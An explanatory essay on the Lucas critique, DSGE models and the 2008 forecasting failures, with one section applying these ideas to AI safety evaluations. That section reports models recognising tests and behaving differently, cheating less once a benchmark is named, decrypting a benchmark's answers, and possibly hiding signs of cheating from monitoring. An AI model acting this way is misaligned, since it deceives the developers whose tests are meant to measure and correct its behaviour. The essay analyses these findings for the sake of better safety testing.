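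The slope of the curve can change as well. In Lucas's model, firms estimate how much of an unexpected price rise comes from general inflation and how much from their own market. They base the estimate on how much each source has varied. If the two variances are equal, firms attribute half of the unexpected rise to their own market and respond only to that half. If the variance of general inflation triples, they respond to only a quarter. A government that tried to exploit the curve with erratic bursts of inflation would therefore flatten it.

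Ignoring expectations can also make a policy look too weak. When Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how tax credits affect firms' investment, they treated each change in the credit as permanent. But governments often use the credit as a temporary boost in a slump, and firms that expect it to disappear have a reason to buy machines while it lasts. Lucas calculated that a credit typically available for one year and then unavailable for five would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one. He expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce this figure somewhat, though the effect could still be several times what Hall and Jorgenson's estimates implied.

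Lucas's remedy was to work out how $\theta$ depends on policy, starting from what people want and what they know. Even then, he thought economists could forecast the effects of a policy only if it followed a *rule* that people understood. If the government makes arbitrary, unannounced decisions, economists can't predict what people will expect, and so can't predict what they will do.

The Lucas critique shows that a relationship can change with policy, but how much it changes is an empirical question. Keynesian economists doubted that the critique explained the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together, and they tried to measure how much people's behaviour had changed. Someone who fully accepts the critique may still find an old equation good enough for a small change of policy.

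### AI models that recognise a test

AI developers measure how often a model misbehaves in tests and use the result to predict how it will behave with real users. These predictions can fail when capability changes. A weak model may leave its monitoring software alone only because it lacks the skill to disable it, in which case its good record tells us little about a more skilled successor. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, the evaluation group METR agreed that the risk from the company's models was low, and gave their limited capability as the main reason.

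It can also go wrong when a model works out that it is in a test. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the cases it takes for real and 1 percent of those it takes for tests, and that it takes all real use for real. If it recognises a share $s$ of the tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate, in percent, of

$$m = 1 \times s + 10 \times (1 - s)$$

With $s = 0.2$ the measured rate is 8.2 percent. If the next version recognises 90 percent of the tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 1.9 percent. This looks like a large improvement in safety to the developer, but the model still misbehaves 10 percent of the time in real use.

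A developer who knew $s$ for both versions could recover the original 1 percent and 10 percent by solving the two equations that the measurements give. But this works only if both versions share those rates, and the developer cannot tell from the test results whether they do. Assuming that they do is the same mistake as keeping $\theta$ fixed.

Models do recognise tests. In 2025, Anthropic's evaluators found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated assessment, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). A year later the company reported 43 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the 43 percent figure comes from tools that read a model's internal state, and counts only transcripts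 in which recognition seemed to influence a choice. The 13 and 43 percent figures therefore measure different things. Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness but came close to American levels within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026).

The trend has not been steady. According to the trade publication Forkast, the independent evaluator Apollo Research found that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mentioned a possible alignment test in 43 percent of samples, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 16 percent. The rate then rose sharply with GPT-6 Astra. The news site Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so it may consider the possibility of a test even more often than its written reasoning shows.

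There is evidence that recognising a test changes what models do, which is why recognition matters for safety testing. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing a model's awareness of being in a test increased its covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. On the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, described a task that gave two Anthropic models an obvious chance to cheat. Adding an opening line about a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the gap between the two models is large.

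OpenAI found the opposite error. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models behaved better in real use than in comparable tests. Some of the largest gaps were in models that most often wrongly guessed the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

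This may also explain peralice's result, since the line about the benchmark told Fable 5.2 both that it was facing a benchmark and what the benchmark measures. It also fits Lucas's account, in which people's responses become predictable only when they and the economist share a view of what is coming. OpenAI's models behaved least predictably when they misunderstood their situation. A developer can't always fix this by explaining the test, because a model that has just read that the test is about respecting restrictions will probably respect them, and the developer wanted to know whether it would do so without being told.

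So a developer who knows that a model recognises tests can't assume that the results are too good, or that they are too bad. Apollo concluded roughly this about Astra. In the statement that Transformer quotes, it said that because the model recognised tests so often, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

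One response is to make tests look more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method that takes real conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details, and uses their openings to see how a new model would behave. This should make the test much harder for the new model to recognise. But users adapt as well. If the new model is better at running a business or writing malicious software, people will ask it for things they never bothered to ask the old one, and the old conversations won't include those requests.

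### Goodhart's law and distribution shift

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The Lucas critique can sound almost identical. Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) describes it as a warning that a relationship may not persist once policymakers try to exploit it.

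Goodhart's law concerns pressure on a measure, which can make the measure fail even if nobody foresees or understands the pressure. Suppose a developer uses a program to look for signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning, and keeps training the model until the program finds none. Training may have removed the cheating or only the signs of it. The signs can disappear even if the model doesn't know the program exists, because training keeps whatever the program fails to detect.

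The Lucas critique is about expectations, and it applies even when nobody is targeting a measure. In the tax credit example, no statistic became a target, but firms changed their plans because they thought the credit would soon end. Both ideas apply to the Phillips curve. The government raises inflation to increase employment, and the relationship breaks down once people expect the inflation.

Ordinary distribution shift can happen without pressure or expectations. A program trained to find tumours in images from one hospital's scanner may do badly when the hospital buys a new one. Lucas noted that new technology also shifts the numbers in economists' equations. The usual remedy is more varied data, such as images from several scanners. This works less well for a model that recognises tests, because adding more tests it can recognise would only give the developer a more precise estimate of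 how it behaves when it recognises one.

In practice, the problem described by Goodhart's law may cause the one described by the Lucas critique. Training a model not to misbehave in tests could produce a model that behaves well whenever its surroundings look like a test, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. The Lucas critique would then apply when the developer uses the test results to predict the model's behaviour in real use.

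### Whether economists' foundations stay put

Lucas's argument supports models with microfoundations only if the foundations are stable. Economists call a parameter *structural* if it stays the same when policy changes, and they usually apply the term to the preference and technology parameters in DSGE models. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, checked this with 184 quarters of US data. They estimated a DSGE model of the kind central banks were adopting, but let some parameters drift over time and assumed that the people in the model knew about the drift.

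As expected, the Federal Reserve responded far more strongly to inflation after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. But the parameters for firms' and workers' behaviour also drifted, which was a problem.

Most of these models use *Calvo pricing*, in which every firm has the same fixed chance of changing its price in any quarter. If the chance is one in four, a price lasts four quarters on average. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez found that the average life of a price was long in the late 1950s, fell as inflation took off in the 1960s, and began to lengthen again in the late 1970s. When inflation is high, a price that was right in January is badly wrong by June, so a firm changes it more often. But then the chance that the model treats as fixed depends on inflation, which depends on policy, and the Lucas critique applies to a model that was meant to escape it.

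They also showed how a parameter can drift even when people's preferences stay the same. They imagined an economy in which people live for two periods and are always equally patient. If an economist fits the standard model, which has one household that lives forever, the estimate of patience will change whenever birth rates change the mix of young and old. The model doesn't represent age, so it wrongly attributes the effect to a change in patience.

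They answered the question in their title with "Less so than we often claim". They acknowledged that their sample was short and their estimates imprecise, and that they had not allowed for shocks whose size varied over time, which can look like drifting parameters. They recommended more work on DSGE models, particularly on pricing that responds to conditions, and did not want the paper read as a sweeping criticism.

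Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, was not convinced by Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez's findings about prices. They had let only one parameter drift at a time, because the methods of the day could not estimate several drifting parameters at once. So when they let firms' behaviour drift, they held the Federal Reserve's policy constant, although they had just shown that it changed. Any effect of the policy change would then have appeared as a change in firms' behaviour.

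Cogley and Argia Sbordone had instead allowed the inflation rate the Federal Reserve was aiming for to change over time, and constant pricing parameters then worked well. The model's expected inflation had a correlation of 0.979 with that of a flexible statistical model. Its typical price lasted 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that other economists had found in data on individual prices. Cogley regarded the question as open, and pointed out that Lucas had called the old models unreliable but had never said that DSGE models were reliable. He argued that if a DSGE model is only an approximation, all of its estimates will tend to shift when policy does, and economists can at best hope that the shifts are small.

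Christiano and his co-authors defend Calvo pricing only for moderate inflation, and they agree that even then it conflicts with some data on individual prices. They keep it because it is tractable and because, in that range, it comes close to more plausible models in which firms find it costly to change their pricing plans. In Musgrave's terms, they have made it a domain assumption. This is a reasonable defence, but the people who most need to know what would happen under high inflation can't use the model to find out.

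They also argue more generally that someone who relies only on observed relationships has no good way to decide which numbers should change under a new policy and which should stay the same. A DSGE model at least forces its users to commit to an answer. They admit that many DSGE models with different policy implications fit national data equally well, but they think data on individual households and firms can distinguish between these models.

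Chatelain and Ralf (2018), in *Publish and Perish*, are less hopeful. They point out that some parts of the models have no microfoundations. Inflation and output respond slowly to events, so economists match this by adding terms that tie current values to past ones or by making the shocks long-lasting. These additions are observed regularities written into the model, so the Lucas critique should apply to them as it did to the old equations.

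Some observed relationships have held up rather well. Christiano and colleagues estimated, without a DSGE model, how the US economy responds to an unexpected interest-rate cut. They repeated the estimate 700 times, varying the technical settings and using starting dates from 1951 to 1985. In nearly all the estimates, output, consumption and investment rose gradually and then fell back, while inflation moved little. The estimates are far from independent, because all 700 samples include the years from 1986 to 2008. But the pattern did not depend on exactly how much of the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s was in the data, even though policy changed a great deal in those years.

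Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that Lucas's remedy is itself open to his critique, a further difficulty that Grossman discusses in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. For example, a government might ask economists to compare two policy rules. If it might switch rules on their advice, people with rational expectations will already have allowed for that possibility, so the economists can't treat the new rule as a complete surprise that will last forever.

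The economist Leonid Hurwicz recognized in 1962 that no parameter is structural in every respect. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez quote his remark that "the concept of structure is relative to the domain of modifications anticipated". For example, the assumption that firms have a fixed chance of changing their prices may hold after a small change in interest rates but fail under high inflation. Users who say that a theory has foundations therefore also have to say which changes those foundations should survive.

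### What might stay constant in an AI system

In an AI system, the closest equivalent to people's preferences is whatever goals or habits training has given it. Economists can at least hope that a change in interest rates won't change people's preferences, but AI developers intend to change a model's habits each time they train it, and they replace their models every few months. Even a perfect description of one model's goals might be out of date by the next release.

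Another candidate is the gap between how a model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. cheema uses the term *evaluation invariance* for how far behaviour stays the same in both cases. In the constructed example, the gap stays at nine percentage points while the measured rate varies, so the gap would be more useful to know. But peralice's two models, one the direct successor of the other, had gaps of 4 and 27 points. If those figures are roughly right, developers will have to measure the gap again for each model. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gave the rate at which the model recognised tests, but offered little on how much that changed its behaviour, or in which direction.

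The counterpart of technology would be limits on what a system can do, such as a lock it can't open. These look more solid than goals because they don't depend on what the system wants, but they do depend on how capable it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models can find obscure facts on the web. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers. The encryption restricted only models that didn't recognise the test or couldn't decrypt the answers.

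Mathematical results about training or about agents in general are stable in a different way, because a proof stays valid. The Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues applied to training, will hold for future models as it does for current ones. But to use it, a developer needs to know how closely a trait such as flattery goes along with reward, and that can change with every new set of training tasks. Theorems from agent foundations have the same limitation, since an AI system that meets their assumptions now may stop meeting them as it becomes more capable.

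Economists needed decades of data to find out whether their parameters drifted. AI developers could check for drift much faster, since they can run old and new models on the same tasks and change what each model believes about its situation. Cogley's objection would apply here too. Someone who compares two models without accounting for how often each recognises the tests may attribute a change to better training when it came from recognising tests more often, much as economists could mistake a change at the Federal Reserve for a change in how firms set prices.

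## What the models failed to predict in 2008

Olivier Blanchard concluded in *The State of Macro* (August 2008) that "the state of macro is good." He wrote that the field had looked like a battlefield for a long while after the 1970s, but that researchers had since largely come to agree on why economies fluctuate and how to study them. That September the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and a recession that had begun in late 2007 became the deepest since the 1930s.

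Blanchard knew that financial markets had been in trouble for a year, and he wrote in the same review that the basic model's treatment of interest rates and asset prices fell short. He described how banks make long-term loans with money that investors can withdraw quickly, so a rush of withdrawals may force them to sell assets cheaply, cut lending or go bankrupt. But he treated this as one of several active research topics, and noted that the turmoil had not yet made output more volatile.

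In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed that the credit crunch was on its way. The British Academy held a forum on her question the following June and sent her a letter. In that letter, *The Global Financial Crisis*, Besley and Hennessy (2009) wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. They mainly blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people". Everyone had seemed to be doing their own job well by the usual measures, they wrote, and nobody had seen what the separate risks added up to. Geoffrey Hodgson found this answer inadequate, as he explains in *Letter to the Queen*, and organised a rival letter in which much of the blame fell on economists' narrow training in mathematical technique.

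### Four kinds of failure

Someone who complains that economists didn't see the crisis coming could mean at least four things, and a model can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others.

The models did not forecast the date of the crisis. This is the most obvious complaint about them, but the failure is excusable, because a forecast of the date would tend to make itself wrong if people believed it. If lenders knew that a bank would fail in September, they would take their money out in August, and the bank would fail then. A model could therefore describe bank failures perfectly without predicting when the next one will happen.

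A more serious complaint is that economists did not warn that the financial system was fragile enough for a fairly small shock to do enormous damage. Such a warning doesn't require a date, just as an electrician can say that the wiring in a house is dangerous without knowing when a fire will start. Besley and Hennessy point out that some institutions did give warnings, including the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England. But most people trusted the banks, one of which reputedly had 4,000 risk managers. Risk managers studied particular loans and financial products, but the danger was to the system as a whole. Inflation, which central banks watched most closely, was low and gave no sign of trouble.

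Critics also complain that the models lacked the mechanism by which trouble in finance reduces output and jobs. A model without it may forecast well for years, but nobody can use it to find out how fragile the banks are or what a rescue would achieve.

Finally, economists misjudged how deep the slump would be and how long it would last. By the end of 2008, it no longer mattered whether anyone had forecast the date of the crisis, but governments needed to know how severe the slump would be to decide how much stimulus to provide.

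### The forecasting record before the crisis

In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) tested whether DSGE models deserved their good reputation for forecasting. They used Frank Smets and Raf Wouters's 2007 model, which economists often treated as the benchmark. The model has slow-moving prices and wages but no financial sector, and economists fit it to seven data series, including output, investment, wages and the interest rate.

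Edge and Gürkaynak compared the DSGE model's forecasts with those of a purely statistical model and with the Greenbook, the Federal Reserve staff's own forecast. The statistical model contains no theory of households or firms and forecasts the same seven series from their values in the previous four quarters. To make the comparison fair, Edge and Gürkaynak gave the models only the data available when the staff made each forecast, and re-estimated the DSGE model each time. The forecasts ran from January 1992 to the third quarter of 2006.

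They first measured each method's root mean squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical miss:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t - \hat{x}_t)^2}$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual value, $\hat{x}_t$ is the forecast and $T$ is the number of forecasts. The DSGE model had smaller errors than both rivals for growth, and for inflation at all but the shortest horizons. Earlier studies had found much the same, and economists had taken those results as a vindication of the model.

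But a forecaster can make small errors simply because there is little to get wrong. If the temperature in some town is always between 19 and 21 degrees, a forecast of 20 degrees every day will never miss by more than one degree, but it won't tell anyone which days will be warmer. So Edge and Gürkaynak also asked how much of the actual variation the forecasts explained. They fitted the line

$$x_t = \alpha + \beta\,\hat{x}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

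For a good forecast, $\alpha$ is zero, $\beta$ is one and the line explains a large share of the variation in $x_t$. The shares they found, in percent, were:

| | Current quarter | Next quarter | Three quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: DSGE model | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Inflation: statistical model | 17 | 3 | 4 |
| Inflation: Federal Reserve staff | 48 | 8 | 2 |
| Growth: DSGE model | 8 | 9 | 8 |
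| Growth: statistical model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Growth: Federal Reserve staff | 13 | 1 | 0 |

The staff were fairly good at estimating inflation in the current quarter, but nobody could forecast it for later quarters. When the DSGE model's forecast for the next quarter was one percentage point higher, actual inflation was on average only about 0.09 points higher. The model did slightly better on growth, but still explained less than a tenth of the variation. Six quarters ahead, an accurate 95 percent range around its inflation forecast would have been 3.6 percentage points wide, which Edge and Gürkaynak thought was not very useful to policymakers.

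Christopher Sims, in a comment published with the paper, objected to calling these forecasts poor. He argued that a forecast is poor only if somebody could have made a better one. The average of inflation over the period did about as well as the DSGE model, but nobody could have known that average in advance. Among the methods that people could have used, the DSGE model was usually as good as any, and its advantage over the statistical model was too large to attribute to chance. Sims said that the wide range reflected how uncertain inflation really was, and that policymakers ought to know this. Sweden's central bank was publishing ranges at least as wide.

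### Why a correct model would also fail

Edge and Gürkaynak tested the DSGE model's forecasts during the Great Moderation, a period of unusually small economic fluctuations that began in the mid-1980s. They argued that even a correct model might have failed to forecast in those years, so they did not conclude that the model was wrong.

The reason is that a good central bank removes the part of inflation that people can predict. Suppose that inflation next year, in percent, will be

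$$\pi = 2 + (1-k)\,d + \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is pressure on prices that everyone can see building up, $\varepsilon$ is a shock that nobody can foresee, and $k$ is the share of the visible pressure that the central bank offsets by changing interest rates. Someone who knows this equation exactly can explain the following share of the variation in inflation:

$$R^2 = \frac{(1-k)^2\,\mathrm{var}(d)}{(1-k)^2\,\mathrm{var}(d) + \mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}$$

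Let the variance of $d$ be 4 and the variance of $\varepsilon$ be 1. If the central bank does nothing, $k = 0$ and the forecaster explains 80 percent of the variation. If it offsets nine tenths of the pressure, the share falls to about 4 percent. The forecaster knows as much as before, but the bank has removed nearly all the predictable variation.

A second forecaster might believe that inflation is always 2 percent plus random noise, whatever the central bank does. This is false, but while $k = 0.9$ the second forecaster's typical error is 1.02 points, compared with 1.00 for the first, so it would take a very long time to tell them apart from their records. If the central bank stopped reacting, the variance of inflation would rise from about 1 to 5, as the first forecaster knows, but the second expects no change. A model's forecasting record in a calm period is therefore weak evidence for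 or against it, even if that record is poor or slightly better than its rivals'.

Sims thought the record did support the DSGE model's claim that interest rates have strong effects on the economy. The model had some success in forecasting changes in interest rates, and he argued that if it had been wrong about their effects, it would have forecast swings in growth and inflation that never happened. This counts in the model's favour, though the second forecaster above would also have forecast stable inflation, for the wrong reason.

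The excuse also has limits. Edge and Gürkaynak admitted that their model does not make inflation completely unpredictable, and they didn't calculate how predictable it should be. Ricardo Reis, in another comment on the paper, pointed out that inflation and growth fell dramatically after 2008 and that the model's errors were large and persistent. If effective monetary policy had caused its earlier failures, such errors should have been very unlikely, unless policy had suddenly stopped working. He thought that larger shocks had exposed the model's faults. Policy may have lost some of its power once US interest rates reached zero, but the Smets-Wouters model has no lower limit on interest rates, so this would explain the errors by something else the model left out.

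Reis also thought economists asked too much of themselves by trying to forecast growth and inflation at all. He preferred to use models to compare policies. No model could have foreseen the terrorist attacks of September 2001, but the Federal Reserve could have used one to choose its response. Reis put the actual cuts in interest rates into the Smets-Wouters model and compared the result with the path the model had forecast before the attacks. In the model, output would have shrunk by 0.2 to 0.3 percent a quarter for most of 2002 and 2003 without the extra cuts.

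Comparing policies is a better use of DSGE models than forecasting, and closer to what economists designed them for. But the comparison is only reliable if the model includes the relevant mechanisms. In 2008 policymakers wanted to know what would happen if they let a large bank fail, and a model without banks could not help them.

### What the forecasters saw during the crisis

Edge and Gürkaynak looked separately at forecasts for three quarters of the recession: the last quarter of 2007, when it began; the third quarter of 2008, when Lehman failed; and the first quarter of 2009, when the extent of the slump became clear. They used the Blue Chip survey of about 50 banks, companies and consulting firms because the Federal Reserve releases its staff forecasts only after five years.

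The DSGE model and the professional forecasters made similar forecasts a year ahead. Both failed to predict the recession, and then its severity, so the failure to forecast when the recession would begin was not unique to DSGE models.

As each quarter approached, though, the professionals' forecasts generally improved, while those from the DSGE and statistical models did not. The professionals could read the news and see monthly figures that the quarterly models could not use. They also knew that interest rates could hardly go below zero, whereas both models forecast deeply negative rates.

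Donald Kohn, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, complained at the paper's presentation that the DSGE model was not useful when policymakers needed it most. They still had to know when to abandon it and recognise what was happening. The model could not help them decide when to do so, because nothing in it corresponded to a banking crisis.

### How the financial accelerator works

Economists had been working on the missing mechanism for more than twenty years. *Agency Costs, Collateral, and Business Fluctuations* (Bernanke and Gertler, 1986) starts from the fact that borrowers know more about their projects than lenders do. A lender worries that the project is worse than it looks, or that the borrower won't work hard on it. Collateral or the borrower's own money in the project reduces these worries and makes borrowing cheaper.

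In a recession, profits fall and assets lose value, so firms have less of their own money to invest. Lenders then charge them more, so they invest less and output falls further. A fall in the value of collateral can also start a recession by itself.

In *The Financial Accelerator in a Quantitative Business Cycle Framework*, Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist built a full model of the economy with slow-moving prices, in which developments in credit markets amplify other shocks and help them spread. They called this effect a *financial accelerator* and found that, with reasonable parameter values, it has a significant influence on booms and recessions.

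The core of it is one equation linking the cost of borrowing to leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its own wealth. In the version that Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide (2014), in *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models*, later used, it is

$$E_t\,[R^k_{t+1} - R_t] = b_t + \zeta\,(q_t + k_t - n_t) + \sigma_t$$

The left side is the *spread*, the amount by which the expected return on capital, such as machines and buildings, exceeds the safe interest rate. On the right, $q_t$ is the price of capital, $k_t$ is its quantity and $n_t$ is the firms' own wealth. All three are logarithms measured relative to their normal levels, so the bracket is approximately the percentage by which leverage is above normal. $\zeta$ determines how strongly the spread responds to leverage. The last term, $\sigma_t$, rises when firms' prospects become more uncertain, and $b_t$ is a separate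 random shock to the extra return investors demand.

Suppose a firm owns machines worth 100 and has borrowed 50 to buy them, so its own wealth is 50 and its leverage is 2. If the price of machines falls by 10 percent, they are worth 90. The firm still owes 50, so its wealth drops to 40 and its leverage rises to 2.25. The logarithm of leverage rises by about 0.12, so with $\zeta = 0.05$ the spread rises by about 0.6 percentage points a quarter.

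A firm that borrowed 80 starts with a leverage of 5. The same fall in price halves its wealth from 20 to 10 and raises its leverage to 9, and its spread rises by about 2.9 points, five times as much. In both cases, borrowing becomes more expensive, so firms buy fewer machines, the price of machines falls again, and the process repeats. Economists can calculate this kind of fragility, in which the damage from a shock of a given size depends on how much the firm had borrowed beforehand.

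If $\zeta$ is zero and $\sigma_t$ is constant, the equation reduces to its counterpart in the Smets-Wouters model. Anyone who used that model was therefore making what Musgrave calls a negligibility assumption, that leverage affects borrowing costs too little to matter. Economists could have avoided this assumption. At the Bank of Canada, Christensen and Dib had fitted a model with the accelerator to data, and their paper, *The financial accelerator in an estimated New Keynesian model* (2008), was online by June 2007.

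The benchmark model therefore left out a mechanism that economists already had, the financial accelerator. That mechanism was also only part of what they needed, because it deals with weakness in the firms that borrow, and in 2008 the lenders themselves were in trouble. Blanchard's review cited older theories of that problem too, including a well-known 1983 theory of bank runs. Most of the work on putting such theories into DSGE models came after the crisis.

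### A forecast with parts available before 2008

To see how well economists would have done with the accelerator, Del Negro and colleagues added it to the Smets-Wouters model and let the central bank's inflation target change over time. The model and both additions were public before 2008.

The model was estimated on US data from 1964 to the third quarter of 2008. It was then given two more numbers that a forecaster could have known in December 2008: the Federal Reserve's average interest rate for the fourth quarter, and the spread between yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and ten-year government bonds. The spread had jumped after Lehman's collapse. Output figures for the fourth quarter were not yet available.

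The model forecast a sharp fall in output of roughly the right size, followed by a very slow recovery. Its forecast of output nearly four years later, in the third quarter of 2012, was remarkably close to the actual level. It also forecast that inflation would stay around 1 percent, and it underestimated the rise in prices over the period by only about 2 percent in total.

The inflation forecast was a surprise because several economists had argued that such models must predict deflation. Robert Hall argued this in 2011 on the grounds that the models tie inflation to slack in the economy and unemployment had been high for years. Del Negro and colleagues confirmed that an older type of equation, which relates inflation to past inflation and unemployment, forecast that prices would fall by about 2 percent a year. The DSGE model did not forecast deflation, because its firms consider future costs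 when they set prices. If they expect the central bank to keep interest rates low until the economy recovers, they also expect their costs to recover, so they have less reason to cut prices.

Del Negro and colleagues acknowledge that the model "grossly over-predicts marginal costs". The cost of producing one more unit fell much further than the model had forecast. When they gave the model the actual costs, its inflation forecast dropped a little but still showed no long deflation. Correcting the wage data for a slow decline in labour's share of income since the 1980s brought the cost forecast much closer to the actual costs but left the inflation forecast almost unchanged.

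The inflation result also depends on very sticky prices. In Del Negro and colleagues' estimates, firms rethink a price only once every 7.7 quarters on average, or nearly two years, compared with about four months in Cogley and Sbordone's. Del Negro and colleagues answer that firms in their model also raise prices automatically in line with past inflation, so every price changes every quarter. That makes the comparison less direct, but these automatic increases are among the additions that critics of DSGE models consider unfounded.

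There are other reasons not to make too much of this success. Del Negro and colleagues published the forecast in 2014, when everyone knew which of the many models from before 2008 was worth trying. They used revised data, although they report that forecasts from the original data were very similar. They also ignored the fact that interest rates could not go below zero, on the grounds that their central forecast stayed above zero. Actual rates turned out much lower than the model predicted and stayed near zero for years.

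The match was also partly luck. By their own analysis, the economy suffered further bad shocks after 2008, but the Federal Reserve provided more stimulus than it had in the past, and the two roughly cancelled out. Without the extra stimulus, the forecast would have looked too optimistic.

The most important limit is that the forecast starts after Lehman's collapse. The model did not predict the jump in the spread, but took it as an input and calculated what would follow. So the test does not show whether economists could have forecast when the crisis would begin, or whether the model would have revealed in 2006 that the system was fragile. The test does show that a DSGE model could contain the mechanism and, once the crisis had begun, give a useful idea of the slump ahead, which policymakers would have welcomed in December 2008.

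### Evidence from calm years

One reason central banks did not already prefer the model with the accelerator is that it made worse forecasts most of the time.

"Dynamic Prediction Pools" (Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, 2014) compared two DSGE models, one with financial frictions and one without. It found that the model with frictions forecast better in periods of financial distress but worse in calm ones. An economist who judged the two by their average accuracy during the Great Moderation would therefore have had good reason to choose the model without frictions, which was the wrong choice for 2008.

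*Calm-period evidence*, gathered while the conditions that would expose a model's or method's weakness are absent, can be dangerous even when it is plentiful, accurate and carefully collected.

An invented example shows how misleading it can be. Suppose an economist starts out thinking that a model without financial frictions and a rival with them are equally likely to be right. Each quarter, the economist compares the probabilities that the two models had given to what actually happened. In every calm quarter, the outcome is 1.1 times as probable under the model without frictions. That is a tiny advantage, and nobody would notice it in a single quarter. But the advantages multiply, so after 60 calm quarters, or 15 years, the odds are

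$$1.1^{60} \approx 300$$

to 1 in favour of the model without frictions. Most people would have stopped using its rival long before then.

Suppose a crisis then causes a slump to which the model without frictions assigned almost no probability, and which is 1,000 times as probable under the model with frictions. Before the crisis, the odds were 300 to 1 in favour of the model without frictions. After this one quarter, they are $1{,}000 / 300$, or a little over 3 to 1, in favour of the model with frictions, despite the previous 15 years of evidence.

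If the calm had lasted longer, the crisis would not have reversed the odds. The Great Moderation lasted over twenty years, and after 90 calm quarters the odds would have been about 5,300 to 1 in favour of the model that then failed in the crisis. The same crisis would have cut them only to about 5 to 1. The economist in this example did the arithmetic correctly but was wrong to ask which model is right in general, when one is better in calm times and the other in a crisis. At the 2010 meeting, Kohn even hoped that the crisis would prove to be an outlier not worth including in the analysis. In calculations like this one, leaving it out would remove the only quarter that favours the rival model.

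A calm period can influence the design of a model as well as the choice between models. Reis pointed out that Smets and Wouters had inherited a structure that economists had spent about 20 years adjusting to fit the data. When Edge and Gürkaynak gave the model only the data available in 1992, its structure still reflected what researchers had learned from later years. They agreed that a test within the period a model was built to explain isn't a test on new data. They expected the next generation of models to include finance and a lower limit on interest rates, and to explain the 2008 recession better. They wrote that the real test of those models would be the first business cycle after their creation.

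Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide's own remedy was to use both models and let the weight on each change over time:

$$p_t(y) = \lambda_t\,p_F(y) + (1-\lambda_t)\,p_N(y)$$

Here $p_F(y)$ is the probability of outcome $y$ under the model with frictions, $p_N(y)$ is its probability under the model without them, and $\lambda_t$ is the weight on the model with frictions in quarter $t$. Because the weight can change, recent forecasts count for more than old ones, and a long calm period can't give either model an overwhelming lead. When financial trouble begins and the model with frictions starts to forecast better, its weight rises quickly.

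Shifting weight between the models helps after a crisis, but the weights move only once one model has begun to outperform the other. To learn how fragile the economy is before a crisis, economists would have to keep running the model that has performed worse for 15 years and take its results seriously before its performance improves.

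## How macroeconomic research changed after the crisis

By early 2009, hardly anyone disputed that the leading macroeconomic models had left out something important. Economists could study financial crises with their existing tools, add finance to their DSGE models, or replace those models. These responses look superficially alike because each produces many papers about the crisis.

### Lakatos on repair and replacement

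The philosopher Imre Lakatos worked out a way to tell them apart in a 1970 essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He argued that scientists work in *research programmes* rather than testing theories one at a time and dropping the ones that fail. Each programme has a *hard core* of assumptions that its members have agreed not to give up, and a *protective belt* of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails.

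Astronomers did this when the planet Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it had to be. In 1846 observers found Neptune about one degree from that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity, which replaced the core of Newton's theory.

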